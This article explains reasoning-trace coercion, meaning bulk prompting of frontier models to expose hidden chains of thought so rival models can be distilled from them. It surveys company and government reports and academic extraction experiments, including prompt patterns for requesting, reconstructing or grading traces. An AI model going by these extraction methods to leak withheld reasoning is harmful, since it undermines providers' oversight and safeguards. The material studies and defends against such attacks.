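# Prompts that extract hidden reasoning from frontier AI models to train rival models

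## What a reasoning trace is and why AI companies hide it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. Companies that sell access to reasoning models usually withhold the trace and show users a summary instead. Since 2025, some users have sent prompts in bulk to make models write out the withheld trace, because it is useful for training other models. Google Threat Intelligence Group named this practice "reasoning trace coercion" in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models.

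Suppose a user asks a model how long a journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. The model might first write: "13 minus 9 is 4, and 15 minus 40 is minus 25. So 4 hours 25? No, the 25 comes off. 3 hours 35. Check: 9:40 plus 3 hours is 12:40, plus 35 minutes is 13:15." This text is the reasoning trace, including a mistake and its correction. The provider instead shows the user a *reasoning summary*, such as "Subtracted the departure time from the arrival time and checked the result." The *final answer* is "3 hours 35 minutes".

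Summarizing doesn't shorten the working itself. In a reply to developers in the forum thread *Massive Regression*, Google explained that the summary comes after the fact and that the model still reasons in full on every query. So the complete text exists on the company's servers even when no user sees it. A trace that the provider withholds in this way is a *hidden trace*, or in OpenAI's vocabulary "protected reasoning". Users can end up paying for it all the same. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that customers got a bill for reasoning tokens they could not read. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, a word or a piece of one.)

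A hidden trace differs from a *reconstructed trace*, which is working that a model writes to fit an answer it already has. Given only "3 hours 35 minutes", any competent model can write a correct subtraction, but the wrong turn would be missing and the text might not resemble what the first model wrote.

### How a trace becomes training data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A well-documented early case comes from Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, who wanted the simplest recipe for a good reasoning model. Their procedure had the steps that most trace distillation has:

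1. Collect prompts. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly competition mathematics, with some science, law and logic.
2. Query the teacher. They sent each question to a Gemini "Flash Thinking" model through Google's programming interface (API), which at that time returned the trace along with the answer.
3. Store each prompt with its trace and answer, then filter. They threw out badly formatted items and any question that either of two smaller models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496 they sampled across subjects, favoring longer traces, until they had 1,000.
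4. Fine-tune the student. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the 1,000 examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

The training in the last step is supervised fine-tuning. The student receives a prompt $x$ and learns to reproduce a target text $y_1, \dots, y_T$ token by token. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the target:

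$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. A target token adds 0.02 to the sum if the student already gave it probability 0.98, and 3.0 if the student gave it probability 0.05. Training then shifts the weights to make the less likely token more probable in that context.

A 20-token answer gives the student $T = 20$ predictions to learn from. Putting a 2,000-token trace before the same answer raises this to $T = 2{,}020$, or 101 times as many. Because the loss is an average over all these predictions, the answer gets only about 1% of the weight, and nearly all the training goes into reproducing the trace.

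The extra tokens help because they break a hard step into small ones. Without a trace, the student has to get from the question to "3 hours 35 minutes" in one step, and the loss indicates only that the answer was wrong. With the trace, the student learns to subtract the hours, subtract the minutes, notice the negative sign, fix it and check, with each token following from the tokens just before it. It also learns to write such steps for itself when it meets a new problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that ordinary training answers written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would need to imitate.

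The factor of 101 does not measure how much more useful the long version is, though. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the student gives the first token of the bare answer a probability of 0.05 and each of the other 19 a probability of 0.9. The log terms sum to about 5. In the long version, suppose it gives 1,900 of the trace tokens a probability of 0.98 each, the other 100 a probability of 0.2 each, and the answer tokens, which now follow the working, 0.95 each. The sum is about 200, or 40 times that of the short version, and the 100 hard tokens supply four fifths of it. The loss is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a token may be hard to predict merely because the teacher happened to pick an unusual word.

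Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments support this. A student trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest traces scored 90.4% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, while one trained on their mixed selection scored 93.0%. The longest-trace student did slightly better on graduate-level science questions (59.6% against 57.6%) but worse overall. Training on the full pool of about 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours instead of 7 and improved results very little. The score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 53.3% against 50.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

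A trace's value doesn't depend only on whether it is correct, either. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the teacher's solutions in the set of 1,000 as correct, and they deliberately kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues against treating traces as a record of thought. The article also cites experiments in which student models trained on false traces with correct answers did as well as those trained on carefully curated traces. If that result holds widely, part of what a student model learns from a trace is its form, such as working step by step, backtracking and checking.

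### How traces came to be hidden

OpenAI set the pattern of hiding reasoning traces when it released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that users would see a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. The company acknowledged that this had disadvantages and said it was training the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

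Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek did the opposite and published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which writes its reasoning visibly between a pair of marker tags. Guo and colleagues had first trained a precursor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it how to reason. The model attempted problems, and an automatic check rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its traces grew longer as it began to check and revise its own work.

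DeepSeek then distilled R1 into smaller models and released those too. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek reported better results from these distilled models than from small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. This largely explains why traces became worth guarding. Reinforcement learning at scale is slow and expensive, but ordinary fine-tuning on the traces can copy much of the result.

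The *s1* experiment, from the same month, suggested that the copying might need very little data. Before training, the Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems. After training on 1,000 traces it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers also made it keep working past the point where it would have stopped. The Gemini teacher solved 18. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student had already learned to reason from its original training data and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. If so, 1,000 traces are enough only for a student that is already strong. Their comparisons also vary *which* traces the student sees but never remove the traces, so they don't show how much of the gain an answer-only dataset would have produced. The researchers needed no trickery to get the traces, because the interface provided them.

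By May 2025, raw traces had been missing from Google's API for some months. On May 20, the day of the developer keynote at its I/O conference, Google also removed them from AI Studio, its web tool for trying out Gemini models. *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) presented the new summaries of the traces as an aid to understanding and debugging. Many developers disagreed. In the thread *Massive Regression*, Ji_LingXuan called the change "a fundamental downgrade", and others said they had used the raw text to find where the model misread a request, check that it had followed instructions, and audit the token count on their bills.

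### The reasons companies give

OpenAI's main stated reason for hiding reasoning traces in 2024 was oversight. The company wanted to read the trace for signs of problems, such as the model manipulating a user. This works only if the trace accurately reflects the model's reasoning, so OpenAI could not train the model to keep its trace polite or compliant with policy. Without that training, the trace may contain things the company doesn't want customers to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

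In 2025, Google publicly gave a product reason for hiding the traces. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, said that very few people read them in the Gemini app, but acknowledged that developers had a real need for them. Some developers suspected that Google's true motive was to stop rivals from distilling the model, and Kambhampati told VentureBeat that raw traces are useful to competitors for distillation. Kambhampati also suggested that companies might hide the raw text because readers would notice how incoherent it is.

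By 2026 the companies were themselves arguing against distillation, mostly on safety grounds. A provider trains its model to refuse certain requests, and also runs filters and account checks on its own servers. A student trained on the teacher's outputs doesn't inherit the filters or account checks, and it learns to refuse only if its training data contain refusals. Someone collecting worked solutions to programming problems has little reason to include any. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) concludes that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as bioweapons development or cyberattacks, and that the danger multiplies if the student's owner publishes its weights. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument about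 coding ability. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeated the safety argument in October, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* took it up in November.

The mechanism is plausible, but Anthropic's February post and the Forum's brief base their case on how distillation works, and neither reports how often a distilled model refuses dangerous requests compared with its teacher. The student's owner can also add its own safeguards. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning could strip the safety protections from any public model, including theirs, so the weakness is not limited to distilled models. This leaves the narrower claim that safeguards do not transfer by default, and that whether the distilled model has them depends on its new owner.

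The safety argument also applies to distillation from plain answers. It justifies hiding *traces* in particular only if they pass on dangerous skills that answers and summaries would not. OpenAI has since tested this by training student models on each. Hiding traces also creates a safety risk. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that the trace is often the first sign that an autonomous agent has stopped following instructions, so customers who can't see it will catch the problem later.

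### Authorized and adversarial distillation

None of these companies objects to distillation itself. Anthropic wrote in its February post that leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek did this with R1. Google Cloud sells distillation as a service. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorized when it happens inside one company or under a permissive open-source license.

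*Adversarial distillation* is distillation without permission from the teacher model's owner, usually in violation of the terms of service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, defines it as "systematic and unauthorized" use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Collecting only final answers in bulk can also meet this definition, so reasoning-trace coercion is just one way to gather the data.

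The distinction between legitimate and adversarial distillation is clear in principle but hard to apply in practice. Both use the same training step, and the Forum concedes that every prompting method on its list of adversarial techniques also has benign uses. A teacher asking for full working on a physics problem may send the same prompt as someone building a dataset. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* observes that developers now often use another company's model for one stage of a long process, such as producing a first batch of synthetic data, which makes it difficult to say how much of the finished student model came from that source.

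## What Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and US agencies reported

Most of what the public knows about reasoning-trace coercion comes from reports that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies issued between February and September 2026. The companies have released very little of their logs, but their descriptions are detailed enough to sort the prompts into three patterns and to work out how much of the reported traffic involved reasoning traces.

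### Three patterns of prompt

The most direct pattern is to ask for the trace. The user poses a hard problem, instructs the model to write out its full reasoning, and stores the problem, reasoning and answer together. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "Chain-of-Thought Exfiltration" and lists difficult science problems and questions about images as typical material. The model may instead write a new explanation in its answer while the hidden trace stays on the server, and the user cannot tell the difference. The provider holds both texts and could compare them, but neither Google's nor Anthropic's threat reports include such a comparison.

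In another pattern, the user supplies a finished answer and openly asks the model to reconstruct a reasoning trace that fits it. The Forum doesn't list this pattern separately, but it matters for judging the cases below because a model can comply without exposing any of its hidden trace.

In the remaining pattern, the model acts as a critic or grader. The user submits some reasoning, perhaps from a model still in training, and asks either for its faults and a better version, or for a score and a full explanation of that score. The Forum treats critiquing and grading as two methods, but both draw out the model's judgment of good reasoning, and hiding the trace does little to prevent either. For grading, the user may not need the explanation, since the score alone can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

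### Google's 100,000 prompts

The case that gave the practice its name is hard to interpret. Google Threat Intelligence Group published one fragment of the prompts, which specified that "language used in the thinking content must be strictly consistent with" the language the user mainly wrote in. The fragment doesn't ask Gemini to disclose its reasoning, and a Portuguese-speaking developer who wanted to follow that reasoning might write the same thing. But the fragment begins with an ellipsis, so the request for the full trace may be in the part Google left out. Google inferred the purpose from the questions, which covered a wide variety of tasks and suggested that someone was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

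Google counted over 100,000 of these prompts. It reported that its systems recognized the attack in real time and "lowered the risk of this particular attack", protecting the internal traces. That wording leaves open whether some prompts succeeded, and Google didn't say how many traces leaked, if any. It also didn't name a suspect. Across its distillation cases, it pointed to researchers and private companies around the world. It reported no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

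### Anthropic's February and September cases

On February 23, eleven days after Google's report, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google had reported much smaller numbers and had not named suspects.

Most of this traffic had no reported connection to reasoning traces. MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges, which Anthropic said targeted tool use and agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task largely on its own. Moonshot made over 3.4 million, covering coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces only in a later phase, for which Anthropic gave no separate count.

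DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, so DeepSeek was collecting reconstructed traces. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would let DeepSeek use the scores as rewards. The February case is therefore good evidence that companies wanted reasoning text, but the 16 million total is a poor measure of how much of it they sought.

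By September, reasoning text had become much more prominent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic reported about reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then trained Qwen models on it |
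| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | Extracted traces to train its models |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Extracted traces that Claude would otherwise have summarized |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Captured traces and used Claude to clean them up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | No trace extraction described; replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

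The counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them Alibaba's, but these are not counts of extracted reasoning traces. Over ten days in June, Zhipu used 770,609 exchanges for the cleaning step, in which Claude edited reasoning that Zhipu already had. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training, but the customers had written ordinary questions rather than extraction prompts. Anthropic doesn't make clear how many relayed requests its totals include.

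Anthropic confirms that some extraction worked. One company, which it doesn't name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A low success rate in testing can therefore understate how well a later campaign will work. If only 12 of 12,000 techniques had worked, the success rate would be 0.1%, but the larger campaign would use only those 12 and could succeed far more often until Anthropic noticed.

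Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows what happened inside another company. The evidence may have come from Anthropic's own logs, since Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build their training infrastructure. Staff at SenseTime, another of the seven companies, had Claude write their distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. If Anthropic could read that work, it had better evidence than traffic patterns alone.

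### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI sent a memo to US lawmakers on February 12, the same day as Google's report. The memo accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models through "obfuscated methods", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

On September 30, OpenAI described a coordinated campaign that it had first noticed in early July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that activity began at a low level on July 1 and rose until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from some 4,000 users that matched the extraction pattern. By July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it had "fully disrupted" the operation. The campaign exploited a weakness in how the service handled stored reasoning, which OpenAI has since fixed.

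The figure of 16,000 requests counts attempts rather than successes, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) points out. Users averaged only about four requests each over two days. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, by contrast, some 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or more than 800 each. The operators of the campaign against OpenAI may have spread out their requests to avoid notice, or many of the users may have been trying a trick that had spread. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so more than one group was able to find it.

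OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was connected. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it published no technical evidence and declined to share more "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply. OpenAI repeated the attribution in November and, according to 日本時事新聞, plans to publish an account of another campaign it recently disrupted.

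### Proxy services and account networks

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Developers in China can buy it from resellers known as "transfer stations". The resellers route customers' requests through stolen access keys or through accounts they open in bulk, often with false identities and stolen payment cards. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because the reseller opens new ones. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

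This arrangement makes attribution harder. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the account alone does not identify the company behind a request. Using a transfer station is not evidence of distillation either, because someone in China who only wants help with programming may need one.

Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata (the technical details attached to each request), and in some cases on reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its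 traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This evidence is a plausible basis for the "high confidence" Anthropic claims, but Anthropic has described it without publishing it, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

A company can also obtain transcripts without sending any extraction prompts. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic reports that SenseTime trained on transcripts from such vendors. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set it up to collect training data.

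### The joint advisory and its dates

The US government took up the accusations in a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, which, according to CNAS, blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI also warned of such attacks, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

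NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware. They consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and list extracting reasoning traces among the more advanced tactics.

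Some of the models listed in the advisory don't fit its timeline. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, its general-purpose model. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released after that period, on September 29, 2025. It also includes Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, both released in August 2025, which might just count as mid-year.

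The dates of DeepSeek's own releases are a bigger problem. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models, including every Claude and Gemini model on the list, came out after that, so they could have contributed only to later versions, such as the R1 update of May 2025. The models already available, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were not reasoning models and had no hidden traces to extract. OpenAI's o1 did have them, but it isn't on the list. The list therefore doesn't support the idea that the original R1 learned from American companies' hidden traces. The agencies may have merged several campaigns under one heading, and the campaigns may still have happened even if the date range is wrong.

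The entry on Moonshot raises a different problem because it includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model's weights under a permissive license and left its reasoning visible, so no special prompts are needed to extract it. Distilling the model would normally count as authorized under the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

### Disputes over Kimi K3 and the volumes

In July, researchers disputed the US claim that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3, its newest model at the time. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they saw no evidence for the claim and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Seven weeks later, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation more specific, writing that Moonshot had trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available line.

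Anthropic's September account doesn't clearly support this. Anthropic identifies Opus, a different line of Claude models, as the main target of Moonshot's relayed requests, and doesn't mention Fable in that case. It acknowledges one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, but the only company it describes targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but there is little public evidence about K3.

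Another objection is that the volumes are too small to explain the accused companies' progress. It is strongest against the February figures for DeepSeek. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distill its own R1 into smaller models. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have supplied less than a fifth of that, even if every one had become a training example.

A small dataset can still have a large effect, as 1,000 traces did in the *s1* experiment. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Anthropic doesn't give the size of those gains or describe the student models, so readers can't judge how far the result applies to a company that already has a strong model.

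The later volumes weaken the objection but don't remove it. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July are about 80 times its February total, and enough for a very large training set. But data collected in July 2026 can't have improved models that DeepSeek released before then. In February Anthropic had already written that the accused companies' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and it used this to argue for export controls on advanced chips. OpenAI also supports stricter chip controls, and a law that would let the government sanction foreign companies for this kind of extraction.

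These interests don't make the counts wrong. A provider can see the number, timing and content of requests in its logs, and can check which replies contained a hidden trace. The logs are much weaker evidence of how much the extracted text improved a rival's model. Measuring that requires comparing models trained with and without the text.

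## Experiments on what extracted reasoning is worth to a student model

In 2026, three academic teams and one at OpenAI each compared student models trained on different versions of a teacher's reasoning, such as the exact trace, its summary, or a trace reconstructed from the summary and answer. One of the academic teams also measured how closely text obtained by prompting matches the trace it is supposed to reveal.

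### Does prompted text match the hidden trace?

Users of a commercial model can't check this, so Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, attacked open-weight models, whose internal traces they could record. They protected each model with a defensive system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and assumed the user could not see the internal trace. They then compared the visible reasoning with the internal trace the model wrote in response to the same extraction prompt, and with the one it wrote when asked the question normally.

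Their measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual form of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Identical texts score 1. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Visible text vs internal trace, same prompt | Visible text vs ordinary trace | Internal trace under extraction prompt vs ordinary trace |
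|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.322 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.640 | 0.292 | 0.328 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.618 | 0.355 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.621 | 0.158 | 0.208 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.255 | 0.222 | 0.370 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.188 | 0.088 | 0.248 |

When the researchers simply asked Qwen3-14B to repeat its reasoning, the visible text scored 0.141 against the internal trace, compared with 0.618 for their extraction prompt. (The 0.618 comes from full, untruncated traces; they also report 0.482 for the same model and prompt style.) Some of the gap is due to length, because a short text can't score well against a long one. The plain request produced 320 tokens on average and the extraction prompt 1,115. Against a 2,000-token trace, a 320-token text would score only 0.28 even if every token matched.

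The overlap of 0.322 with the ordinary trace is 0.075 below the overlap of 0.397 that Qwen3-14B's internal trace had with its ordinary one under the plain request. Both figures are low partly because a model doesn't reason in the same words twice.

The extraction prompt apparently changed how Qwen3.6-27B reasoned and then exposed the changed reasoning. The model's visible text matches its internal trace from the same request as closely as Qwen3-14B's visible text matches its own. Lu and colleagues call Qwen3.6-27B "essentially immune" because its visible text hardly resembles its ordinary trace, but a provider would still count the exposed reasoning as a leak. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a better example of resistance, since its visible text resembled neither of its traces.

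These figures may not apply to commercial models. A provider can train a model to refuse such requests and can check its output before the user sees it, while Lu and colleagues' main tests relied on instructions and an assumed redaction. They excluded commercial models because the providers' terms restrict automated extraction and training on outputs, and they acknowledge that those systems may suppress or isolate traces in other ways. Even within the Qwen family, scores differed enough that one model's score is a poor guide to another's.

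Prompted traces helped a student model, though not always as much as the teacher's internal traces. Lu and colleagues sent 10,000 prompts to Qwen3-14B and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results. On MATH500, the competition mathematics set from the *s1* experiment, the student scored 71.0% before training. It scored 75.8% after training on prompted traces that had led to correct answers, and 70.3% after training on internal traces. On mathematics questions from India's engineering entrance exam, internal traces raised the score from 32.2% to 48.5%, while prompted traces raised it only to 35.2%. Lu and colleagues' headline figure, that prompted traces achieved 96.7% of the benefit of internal traces, doesn't show this gap because it is an average over several tests.

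They also tested an answer-only dataset, which the *s1* experiment had not included. Training on bare answers cut the MATH500 score from 71.0% to 25.5%, probably because the student learned to skip its working. This makes answer-only training a weak baseline, since training on almost any text that shows some working will produce a higher score. The untrained student is a fairer comparison, and training on summaries didn't improve on it either, leaving MATH500 at 69.3% and lowering the entrance-exam score to 25.7%.

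### Training on reconstructed traces

A student may not need reasoning written by the teacher itself. DeepSeek asked Claude to write reconstructed reasoning, but Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a separate model to do it. They took traces from an openly available reasoning model, had another model summarize them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reconstruct the full trace from the question, summary and answer. They then applied it to the outputs of a different teacher.

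They first used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, because its real traces are available for comparison. To imitate an attacker without a strong reasoning model, they trained the reconstruction model on traces from a much weaker one with 1.5 billion parameters. The reconstructed traces averaged 4,972 tokens, against 6,131 for R1's own, and had a ROUGE-L score of only 0.25. Training on the reconstructed traces still raised the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student's score from 28.3% to 36.3% on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics from the same Indian exam. This was about half the gain from training on R1's real traces, which raised the score to 43.7%. Training on summaries with answers lowered it to 24.0%.

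The results were less clear for GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model with hidden traces. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173.28. When the weak model supplied the training data for reconstruction, the Qwen student scored 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 19.7% after training on the weak model's own traces. When R1 supplied that data, the student scored 43.7%, the same as after training directly on R1's traces, so an attacker who already had R1 would have gained nothing on this test by querying GPT-5.4 mini. Compared with training on R1's own traces, the Qwen student scored higher on MATH500 (76.0% against 72.2%) but lower on the coding test LiveCodeBench (28.9% against 33.2%), and a Llama student scored lower on both mathematics and science.

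Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect their method to help most when the teacher is much stronger than any model the attacker already has. They didn't test such a teacher. They also couldn't compare against GPT-5.4 mini's real traces, so the experiment doesn't measure how much hiding those traces reduced the student's performance.

Coding was a weak point throughout. When Lu and colleagues tried a version of the same method with Qwen3-14B as the teacher, their student's score fell from 15.8% to 2.6% on LiveCodeBench and from 32.2% to 23.9% on the entrance-exam mathematics, but rose from 2.2% to 20.0% on the 2025 AIME, or about five more problems out of 30. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reconstructed traces have a mathematical style of reasoning and an answer format that are poorly suited to programming.

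### OpenAI's test of full traces against summaries

On November 20, OpenAI published an experiment that favors hiding the exact trace. An "Astra-class" teacher performed programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Students built from a single starting model learned from either the full traces or the summaries that users see, and then had a light round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and on a second security test, SEC-bench Pro. 日本時事新聞 gives these scores for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

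| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces scored higher in every comparison. Reinforcement learning widened its lead over the student trained on summaries from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench. On SEC-bench Pro the lead narrowed from 11.8 to 7.8 points, because the summary-trained student improved from almost nothing to more than twice what the full-trace student had scored before reinforcement learning. A provider that tested only before reinforcement learning would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with summaries.

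The result reversed at a small budget of about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench at that budget, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. This may be because full traces teach a student to reason at length, so it can run out of tokens before finishing. The value of the exact trace therefore depends partly on how many tokens the student's owner allows for each task.

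OpenAI concluded that full traces, even from permitted work, can teach skills that extend beyond the original tasks, and that protecting these traces limits the transfer of dangerous capabilities. The experiment supports the first conclusion, because the teacher's tasks were defensive and ExploitBench measures attacks. But it covers only one starting model and one training recipe, and OpenAI says it will test others. It also compares full traces only with unmodified summaries, whereas an attacker could first expand the summaries into reconstructed traces.

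### When reinforcement learning erases the difference

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested that approach in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a serious attacker would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which usually improves a model more. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.7% on three mathematics tests after reinforcement learning alone, compared with 36.6% after distillation. For smaller models that they could train both ways, distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

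The two methods do different jobs. Supervised fine-tuning makes the student more willing to try approaches it would otherwise almost never use. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whichever attempts succeed, but it needs some successes to work with. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

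If a rough trace raises $p$ from 0.1% to 2%, the student still fails almost every time on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts rises from 12% to 92%. Reinforcement learning can then reward those successes and make them more frequent, so the trace only has to be good enough to start this process.

To test the idea, Javaheri and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B as the student and an openly available 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. A small, ordinary Llama model reconstructed full-length traces from summaries of the teacher's traces. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on exact traces outscored the one trained on reconstructed traces on all three tests. Afterward, the two scored about the same on the two harder tests. The student trained on exact traces scored 23.6% on Minerva Math and 19.4% on MATH500, and the other scored 22.5%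 and 21.0%. Reinforcement learning alone gave 17.3% and 14.8%.

The two students did equally well on the harder tests, but not on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. There the student trained on exact traces scored 48.7% and the one trained on reconstructed traces scored 36.7%, which was worse than a student that had skipped distillation (40.7%). A second round of both kinds of training reversed this loss but opened a small gap on the harder tests, where the student trained on exact traces led by 26.1% to 23.5% and 22.4% to 20.6%.

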